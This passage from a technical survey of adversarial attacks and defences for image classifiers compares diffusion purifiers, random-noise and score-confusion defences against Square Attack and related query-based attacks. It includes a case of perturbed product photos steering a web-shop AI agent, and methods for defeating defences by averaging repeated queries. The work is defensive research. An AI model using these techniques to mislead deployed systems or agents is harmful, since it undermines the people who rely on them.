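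These are the largest drops that a smooth perturbation causes in any purifier discussed here, and they fit the calculation that coarse content survives the noise. But the attack uses full gradients, so the results don't show how well score-based search would do. It also replaces the L-infinity limit with a perceptual one. Kassis and colleagues use low frequencies because such changes resist the noise and can be larger before anyone notices. By the KL formula, doubling a perturbation's size makes it four times as distinguishable after noising, whatever its pattern.

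One of their further tests suggests that the size of the perturbations mattered a good deal. They put DiffPure in front of an adversarially trained classifier, and the low-frequency attack still reduced robust accuracy to 0.78%. If the classifier was trained with the standard budget of 8/255, it should have resisted many perturbations within that budget, including smooth ones. The drop would be easier to explain if the attack's perturbations were well outside that budget.

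Two more runs would separate the causes. One would keep the filters and limit the change in each colour value to 8/255, and the other would drop the filters and keep the LPIPS limit.

An attack is not guaranteed to succeed just because it has a perceptual limit instead of a norm bound. StAdv, which warps the picture slightly instead of recolouring it, also has no norm bound. DiffPure kept 55.0% accuracy against it in the original evaluation, compared with 70.0% against L-infinity AutoAttack on the same classifier. Kassis and colleagues found that StAdv could not produce inconspicuous examples when the defence used majority voting.

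### More noise, or different noise

Since more noise removes coarser patterns, one response is to add more and then repair the damage. *NADD* (Nguyen, Ta and colleagues, 2026) adds more noise to the picture than earlier purifiers do, and adds extra noise during the reverse process. To stop the result from drifting into another class, a correction step steers it into a ring around the input. The ring has an inner limit because the input and its nearest neighbours may be adversarial.

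NADD reached 44.23% accuracy on ImageNet under AutoAttack with a budget of 4/255, about two points more than the previous best. It takes 1.08 seconds per image, compared with 47 for the slowest earlier method. This result does not show how well the purifier handles square-shaped perturbations. Extra noise should help against them, but a correction that keeps the output near the input could restore some of their colour shift, as GDMP's guidance may have done.

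Other purifiers adapt the noise to the input. Divide-and-Conquer adds more noise where a network's attention is concentrated, and SSNI sets one noise level for each image. MANI-Pure and the purifier that copies low-frequency content from its input both focus on removing high-frequency noise, so they are poorly suited to large square perturbations, which are mostly low-frequency.

*AMRM-Pure* (Dou, Gao and colleagues, 2026) avoids assumptions about frequency. It uses a network that hides some patches of a picture and reconstructs them from the others. The network reconstructs attacked pictures badly because the perturbation makes it draw on unrelated patches. The purifier changes the input in small steps until the reconstruction improves.

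The best version, which they also fine-tuned with a classification loss, kept 62.13% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under a 200-step PGD attack on the whole pipeline that averages gradients over 20 noise draws. They list DiffPure at 42.20%, with a different classifier. The same version kept 75.83% under AutoAttack, which Dou and colleagues consider too lenient for diffusion models. These attacks are mainly gradient-based. A uniform shift across several neighbouring patches might disturb the relations between them less than static does. If so, this purifier would have its own weakness, but only a test with squares could show it.

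### Low-frequency perturbations on web pages

Lin and colleagues made the most direct comparison between a diffusion purifier and simple transformations under structured perturbations. They tested an AI agent that looks at a web-shop page and chooses one of five products. The attacker perturbs the photograph of a wrong product so that the agent picks it. The attacker knows the agent's model but not the purifier, and may change each colour value by up to 64/255, enough to be plainly visible.

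Each page was tested with eight perturbations. Five were low-frequency, and Lin and colleagues had optimised the other three to survive JPEG compression, rescaling, noise and blur. A defence got credit for a page only if the agent chose correctly under the worst of the eight.

A fast version of Divide-and-Conquer kept 85.0% of 60 pages and lowered clean accuracy by 3.0 points. The best simple transformation that lowered clean accuracy by no more than 3.0 points kept 40.0%. Very heavy JPEG compression, at quality 10, kept 68.3% but lowered clean accuracy by 7.5 points.

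Cha and colleagues had found the reverse against Square Attack, where simple transformations did better than their neural purifier. Lin and colleagues matched the defences' clean accuracies, which Cha and colleagues did not. Lin and colleagues also scored each page on its worst perturbation, so the diffusion purifier must have kept at least 85.0% against each low-frequency perturbation on its own. This purifier does not fit the argument that denoising defences struggle against structured noise, if struggling means doing worse than other defences against the same attack, as Cha and colleagues meant it.

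The low score of the simple transformations is harder to interpret, because the three hardened perturbations may account for most of it. Lin and colleagues built those perturbations to survive exactly this kind of processing. Hardening made a clear difference in a separate test with photographs containing text and a budget of 8/255. JPEG at quality 20 kept 70.6% when the attacker had prepared for qualities of 60 and above, but 58.5% when the attacker had also prepared for qualities down to 10.

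The diffusion purifier's success also shows the limits of the averaging calculation. Its weaker noise setting, $t = 0.2$, corresponds to about 92 levels. A 64-level shift would stand out from that noise even in a square 2 pixels wide, so some trace of the low-frequency perturbations probably survived, but not enough to mislead the agent on most pages. The attacker had fitted the perturbations to the undefended model, and whatever remained after purification may not have had the same effect. A visible 64-level pattern, unlike a faint one, may also look unnatural enough for the denoiser to remove.

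Divide-and-Conquer normally adds stronger noise inside its attention mask. On these pages, the mask gave no more robustness than a single noise level across the whole image when both reduced performance on clean inputs equally. Estimating the perturbation's strength from the input did not help either.

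## When the attacker queries the purifier and classifier together

A score-based attacker who queries a service with a purifier attacks the purifier and classifier together, even without knowing that the purifier is there.

### Selection through the purifier

Write $f$ for the classifier's margin and $m$ for the purifier. Against the bare classifier, Square Attack keeps a change $\delta$ if it lowers $f$. Against the whole pipeline, it keeps the change only if

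$$f(m(x+\delta)) < f(m(x))$$

If the purifier removes a change, the margin stays the same and the attacker discards that change. The attacker therefore accumulates only changes that still reduce the margin after purification, whatever the purifier assumes about noise.

To see the effect of a blur, suppose a toy classifier's margin is a weighted sum of pixel values, with weights of 1.2 and −0.8 alternating in a checkerboard pattern. Seven passes of the Gaussian blur spread each pixel's change over its neighbours, so the classifier multiplies that change by a mixture of both weights, which averages 0.2. The table shows how the margin moves when the attacker changes pixels by 8 levels.

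| Change | Classifier alone | Behind the blur |
|---|---|---|
| Lower one pixel of weight 1.2 | −9.6 | −1.6 |
| Raise one pixel of weight −0.8 | −6.4 | +1.6 |
| Do both throughout a 20-by-20 square | −3,200 | 0 |
| Lower the whole 20-by-20 square | −640 | −640 |

The fine pattern is five times as effective as the uniform square against the classifier alone. When the image is blurred first, the fine pattern has no effect, while the uniform square is as effective as before. Changing a single pixel barely affects the margin.

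An attacker who proposed changes to one pixel at a time would end up with the same uniform square, because the blur makes lowering any pixel help the attack and raising any pixel hurt it. That would take at least 400 queries, while Square Attack could find the square in one or two. Structured proposals save queries here, but the purifier determines which perturbations work.

A purifier's failure against Square Attack in a whole-pipeline test is therefore weak evidence that the noise's structure makes it hard to remove. The attack may have found a weakness specific to that purifier, as the purifier-aware gradient attack on NCIS did.

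### Deterministic purifiers can speed up the attack

The strongest claim about whole-pipeline attacks is that some purifiers make them easier. *PuriDefense* supports it with a theorem about attacks that estimate gradients. Let $L_0(m)$ be the purifier's Lipschitz constant, the fastest rate at which an output pixel can change as the input changes. The number of queries that guarantees convergence is then proportional to

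$$L_0(m)^3\left(\frac{4\nu^2}{\mu^2}+\frac{4\nu}{\mu}L_0(m)\sqrt{d}+L_0(m)^2 d\right)$$

Here $\mu$ is the size of the attacker's trial steps and $d$ is the number of colour values. The defender may choose at random among several purifiers, and $\nu$ is an upper bound on how far their outputs can differ. With a single deterministic purifier, $\nu$ is zero and the expression reduces to $L_0(m)^5 d$. A purifier that shrinks differences between pictures to 80% of their original size would cut the guaranteed number of queries to about a third. Adding purifiers with different outputs raises $\nu$ and therefore the number of queries.

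The theorem is weak because convergence only means reaching a point where the gradient is small, and shrinking the differences between pictures makes the gradient smaller everywhere. For example, a purifier that turned every picture grey would make the attack "converge" at once, although the attack could never succeed.

The proof also assumes that each output pixel depends only on the input pixel at the same position, but a blur mixes neighbouring pixels. One pass of the blur has a per-pixel constant of about 0.43, yet it does not reduce a uniform shift at all. The blur weakens static without weakening large squares, so a single constant cannot describe its effect on both.

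### How PuriDefense works

The defence splits each picture into patches and sends each patch to a randomly chosen purifier from a pool of twelve. The purifiers are small networks that rebuild each pixel from features of the surrounding area. All twelve were trained on gradient-based attacks, but they differ in training attack, network design and size. Only one purifier processes each patch, so a larger pool does not slow the defence.

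The experiments used 1,000 CIFAR-10 pictures with a budget of 8/255 and 2,000 ImageNet pictures with a budget of 4/255. The attacker queried the defended system. The last four columns of the table below show robust accuracy against L-infinity Square Attack. DISCO is an earlier purifier of the same general kind, used here without randomness. The random-noise defence adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of about 10 levels.

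| Defence | Clean, CIFAR-10 | Clean, ImageNet | CIFAR-10, 200 queries | CIFAR-10, 2,500 queries | ImageNet, 200 queries | ImageNet, 2,500 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.8% | 76.5% | 26.6% | 0.9% | 37.6% | 5.2% |
| Spatial smoothing | 76.4% | 68.2% | 5.7% | 0.0% | 28.8% | 2.3% |
| DISCO | 86.3% | 67.7% | 21.0% | 2.1% | 34.5% | 5.1% |
| Random noise | 77.1% | 64.7% | 64.1% | 60.5% | 62.3% | 60.1% |
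| PuriDefense | 84.1% | 66.7% | 77.3% | 67.8% | 65.0% | 59.1% |
| Adversarial training | 85.5% | 57.5% | 77.5% | 67.3% | 52.9% | 46.8% |
| PuriDefense with adversarial training | 84.6% | 57.8% | 81.5% | 78.7% | 55.4% | 53.2% |

Smoothing sped up the attack, and its lower clean accuracy explains only part of the difference. After 200 queries on CIFAR-10, the smoothed system kept about 7% of its clean accuracy, compared with 28% for the undefended one. In a separate test on a smaller CIFAR-10 network, Square Attack also converged faster behind transformations that shrink the space of images, and more slowly as the pool of random purifiers grew.

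The speed-up also occurred without squares. After 200 queries of NES, which searches with independent noise, accuracy was 83.4% for the undefended CIFAR-10 network and 50.7% for the smoothed one. Smoothing may move many pictures closer to a decision boundary, which would help any attack.

The deterministic DISCO gave almost no protection against 2,500 queries of Square Attack, while PuriDefense, which chooses randomly among similar purifiers, kept most of the clean accuracy. Adding random noise did slightly better than PuriDefense on ImageNet, even though it doesn't try to remove any perturbation. Much of PuriDefense's advantage over DISCO therefore probably comes from unpredictability. *PuriDefense* reports no attack that averages repeated queries, which is the obvious way to counter that unpredictability.

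### How noise hides an improvement

Suppose a square lowers the true margin by 0.01, but randomness in the purifier adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 to every margin the attacker sees. The attacker compares two noisy values, so the noise in their difference has a standard deviation of $0.05\sqrt{2}$, or about 0.071. If the noise is Gaussian, the square appears to help with probability

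$$\Phi\left(\frac{0.01}{0.071}\right) \approx 56\%$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. An equally harmful square looks helpful 44% of the time, so the search is hardly better than a coin flip.

The attacker can submit each picture $n$ times and average the results, which divides the noise by $\sqrt{n}$. The last column shows how many squares the attacker can then try with 2,500 queries.

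| Queries per picture | Chance of a correct decision | Squares tried |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56% | 1,250 |
| 10 | 67% | 125 |
| 100 | 92% | 12 |

The standard version of Square Attack saves queries by storing the best margin so far instead of measuring it again. This is risky when the measurements are noisy. If noise made the stored value 0.10 lower than the true margin, a new square that lowers the true margin by 0.01 has less than a 4% chance of measuring below the stored value.

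Large improvements are much harder to hide. A square that lowers the margin by 0.2 looks helpful more than 99% of the time with one query per picture. Square Attack can produce differences of this size, especially early in the run, because it changes a whole region by up to twice the budget.

### Adding a little noise to every query

In *On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise*, Byun, Go and Kim (2021) proposed adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.01, or about 2.5 levels, to each query. On CIFAR-10, they measured the resulting noise in the margin at about 0.04, close to the value in the example. The defence takes one line of code, and it lowered ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet only from 76.13% to 75.47%. Across six attacks with 20,000 queries each, the average success rate fell from 87.9% to 10.0%.

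They did not test Square Attack. When Javeri and colleagues ran it on CIFAR-10 against noise of the same size, L-infinity Square Attack succeeded 80.5% of the time within 1,000 queries, down from 99.4%. The success rate of the L2 version of Bandits, which estimates gradients from small differences in the score, fell from 82.7% to 11.6%. This contrast fits the idea that small noise mainly hides small changes in the score.

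Byun and colleagues argue that averaging cannot fully undo the defence, because the average score of many noisy copies differs from the score of the original picture. In their example, the score is the sum of the squared pixel values, and noise raises its average by $d\sigma^2$, or about 15 for a 224-by-224-pixel picture. But noise raises every picture's average by the same amount, so the increase cancels when the attacker compares two pictures. In general, an attacker doesn't need the noiseless score, because the deployed system never uses it.

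Their practical point, that averaging needs many queries to help much, is stronger. They tested it with HopSkipJump, an attack that uses only the predicted labels, by taking the majority label over repeated queries. With 50,000 queries in total, submitting each picture five times gave a success rate of 29.3%, against 29.0% without repetition. With 200,000 queries, submitting each picture 20 times gave 46.6%, against 31.0% without repetition.

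Repeating queries starts to help sooner with Square Attack. In *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, Qin, Fan and colleagues (2021) used noise twice as strong and allowed 10,000 queries in total, including repeats. The table shows how often the attack failed.

| Attack and dataset | No repetition | 5 queries averaged | 10 queries averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square Attack, CIFAR-10 | 30.1% | 16.2% | 12.1% |
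| Square Attack, ImageNet | 35.3% | 20.0% | 17.1% |
| Bandits, ImageNet | 60.4% | 52.3% | 49.0% |
| NES, ImageNet | 76.2% | 77.5% | 78.1% |

Averaging cut Square Attack's failure rate by more than half on both datasets but made NES slightly less successful. NES took trial steps of 0.001, one-twentieth the size of the defender's noise, so ten repetitions were probably too few to make up for the lost iterations.

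Qin and colleagues argue that the defence's effect depends on the ratio of the defender's noise to the attacker's step size, and that earlier work overestimated the protection from small noise by ignoring larger steps. For random search, they prove that the attack misjudges a change $h$ in the margin with probability at most $2L_0(f)\nu\sqrt{d}/|h|$, where $L_0(f)$ is the classifier's Lipschitz constant and $\nu$ here is the size of the noise. *PuriDefense* has a similar theorem for its random purifiers. Both results are upper bounds, so they allow for more errors as the noise grows but do not guarantee any.

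When the attacker tuned both the step size and the number of repetitions, the same noise made Square Attack fail on only 11.6% of CIFAR-10 pictures and 10.1% of ImageNet pictures. Qin and colleagues could use stronger noise after training the classifier to tolerate it. Noise of 0.05 combined with adversarial training raised the attack's failure rate to 73.0% on CIFAR-10 and 38.6% on ImageNet, but accuracy on clean ImageNet pictures was only 58.15%.

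Noise also does little against an attacker who needs few comparisons. Byun and colleagues found that their defence alone could not stop an attack that takes approximate gradients from substitute networks and refines them with queries.

### Randomness helps a persistent attacker

A random defence gives an attacker several chances with the same picture. Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) call this the "Nag Factor" in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*. If a system labels an attacked picture correctly 90% of the time, it has only a 35% chance of being right on all of ten independent attempts. A deterministic system gives the same answer every time, so resubmitting the picture doesn't help the attacker.

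Making DiffPure deterministic by reusing the same noise for every query lowered its robust accuracy under APGD from 88% to 67%. Alternating between two noise patterns brought it back to 83%, and with three patterns it was as high as with fully random noise.

Lucas and colleagues conclude that most of the robustness comes from the denoising. But the recovery with three patterns suggests that the last 21 points may come only from confusing this particular attack, since an attacker who averaged over the three patterns could attack all of them at once. The 67% is not a firm estimate either, because stronger gradient attacks on DiffPure have since reduced its accuracy further.

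### Misleading scores without randomness

Averaging removes random noise but not a consistent bias. Javeri and colleagues therefore proposed the Gradient Confusion Defense, which leaves the picture and the predicted label alone and changes the returned probabilities. It looks for probabilities whose margin $\tilde f$ changes in a different direction from the true margin $f$:

$$\min\ \langle \nabla_x f(x), \nabla_x \tilde f(x)\rangle \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\hat y - \tilde y\|_1 \le \xi$$

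Here $\hat y$ and $\tilde y$ are the true and returned probabilities, and $\xi$ limits the sum of the changes. Solving this exactly is hard, so the defence uses an approximation based on how the network's outputs respond to each input value. The attacker then tends to follow a direction that does less to lower the true margin.

On CIFAR-10, with 1,000 queries per image, the defence reduced the success rate of L-infinity Square Attack from 99.4% to 30.7%, and that of the L2 version from 87.8% to 4.2%. The L-infinity attacks that succeeded took only 11 queries on average, so most of them probably needed little more than the initial stripes. On ImageNet with a vision transformer, the defence reduced the L-infinity rate from 97.9% to 33.8%. AAA, an earlier defence that also reshapes the scores, lowered it further, to 26.7%.

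Javeri and colleagues prove a lower limit on how often random search misjudges a step. For very small steps in Gaussian directions, the limit is $\theta/180°$, where $\theta$ is the angle between the true gradient and the gradient implied by the returned scores. Along Square Attack runs on ten CIFAR-10 images, the average angle was about 25° to 28°, for which the limit would be only 14% to 16% of steps. Square Attack's steps are also neither small nor Gaussian, so the theorem cannot explain most of the measured protection.

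The tests against attackers who know about the defence are unconvincing. One attack averaged ten outputs for each query, which gains nothing against a deterministic defence and uses up the query budget. The other reversed direction when progress stalled. The better of the two succeeded on 30.1% of the ImageNet pictures, less than the 33.8% for ordinary L-infinity Square Attack on the same network. An attacker could also ignore the scores and use only the labels, which the defence never changes.

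The defence also distorts the probabilities that honest users receive. They differed from the true ones by 0.58 on average, summed over all classes, where the largest possible difference is 2. This distortion would matter to anyone who uses the probabilities to decide which answers to trust. The defence adds about 15% to the time per query.

### Square Attack as a check for gradient masking

Researchers run Square Attack on purifiers because it needs only scores. An attacker with full access can use gradients or ignore them and run Square Attack, so a well-run gradient-based attack should do at least as well. If Square Attack does clearly better with the same perturbation budget, the gradients were probably misleading.

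When the purifier rounds pixel values to 3 bits, for example, a tiny change to a pixel almost never alters its rounded value, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. But if a square shifts a pixel value by 16 levels, the value crosses a rounding threshold about 44% of the time, and the attacker can see the effect in the score.

Andriushchenko and colleagues demonstrated the check on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. They took a network adversarially trained against L-infinity perturbations and attacked it with L2 perturbations, a setting where gradient masking was already known to hinder PGD. The table shows robust accuracy.

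| Attack | L2 budget 2.0 | L2 budget 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, 1 start | 79.6% | 69.2% |
| PGD, 100 starts | 59.8% | 36.0% |
| Bandits | 80.1% | 32.4% |
| SimBA | 87.6% | 75.8% |
| SignHunter | 95.9% | 94.9% |
| Square Attack | 16.7% | 2.4% |

With a budget of 2.0, the network appeared more than three times as robust under even 100 restarts of PGD as under one run of Square Attack. The other score-based attacks also did badly, so access to scores alone is not enough to make an attack effective. Bandits measures the effect of small steps, so it can be hindered by the same uninformative gradients as PGD. SignHunter checks only a limited set of L2 perturbations, in which every value changes by the same amount.

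The same pattern appeared with Clean Logit Pairing and Logit Squeezing, two training methods whose apparent robustness came from masking. On MNIST with an L-infinity budget of 0.3, a single run of PGD left accuracies of 62.4% and 70.6%. PGD needed 10,000 restarts to bring them down to 4.1% and 5.0%. One run of Square Attack with up to 20,000 queries lowered them to 6.1% and 2.6%.

Purifiers can also mask gradients. Räber and colleagues found that the Hyperprior codec defended well against attacks that computed gradients through it, but classification accuracy collapsed under attacks that avoided those gradients or replaced them with approximations. With CRDR, a codec that produces more realistic images, attacks using the true gradients were the most effective or nearly so, which suggests that its robustness did not depend on masking.

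### When Square Attack does badly

If Square Attack finds adversarial examples that PGD missed, the defence has a real weakness. Finding none is much less informative, because the search may have run out of queries. In the *PuriDefense* tests, the undefended ImageNet network still had 37.6% accuracy after 200 queries, about half its clean accuracy, but only 5.2% after 2,500. A purifier tested with 200 or 300 queries could therefore look moderately robust just by slowing the search a little.

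Randomness in the purifier makes a low success rate even harder to interpret, because it disturbs the attack's score comparisons even if the purifier removes none of the perturbation. It can also produce false successes, because the search stops at the first wrong label, which may come from one unlucky purification. A majority vote over freshly purified copies of the final image gives a fairer result.

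Gradient-based tests of random purifiers need similar care because, as Hoang and colleagues note, the attacker must average gradients over independent runs of the purifier. *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (2026) describes such purifiers as particularly vulnerable once the attacker computes the gradients accurately.

A tester could separate the two effects in PuriDefense by fixing which purifier handles each patch during the search, so that every score comparison is exact. If accuracy then fell from 67.8% towards DISCO's 2.1% on CIFAR-10, the random choice of purifier had been protecting the system by making the score comparisons noisy. Running the adversarial images through fresh random choices would show how many of the perturbations still worked.
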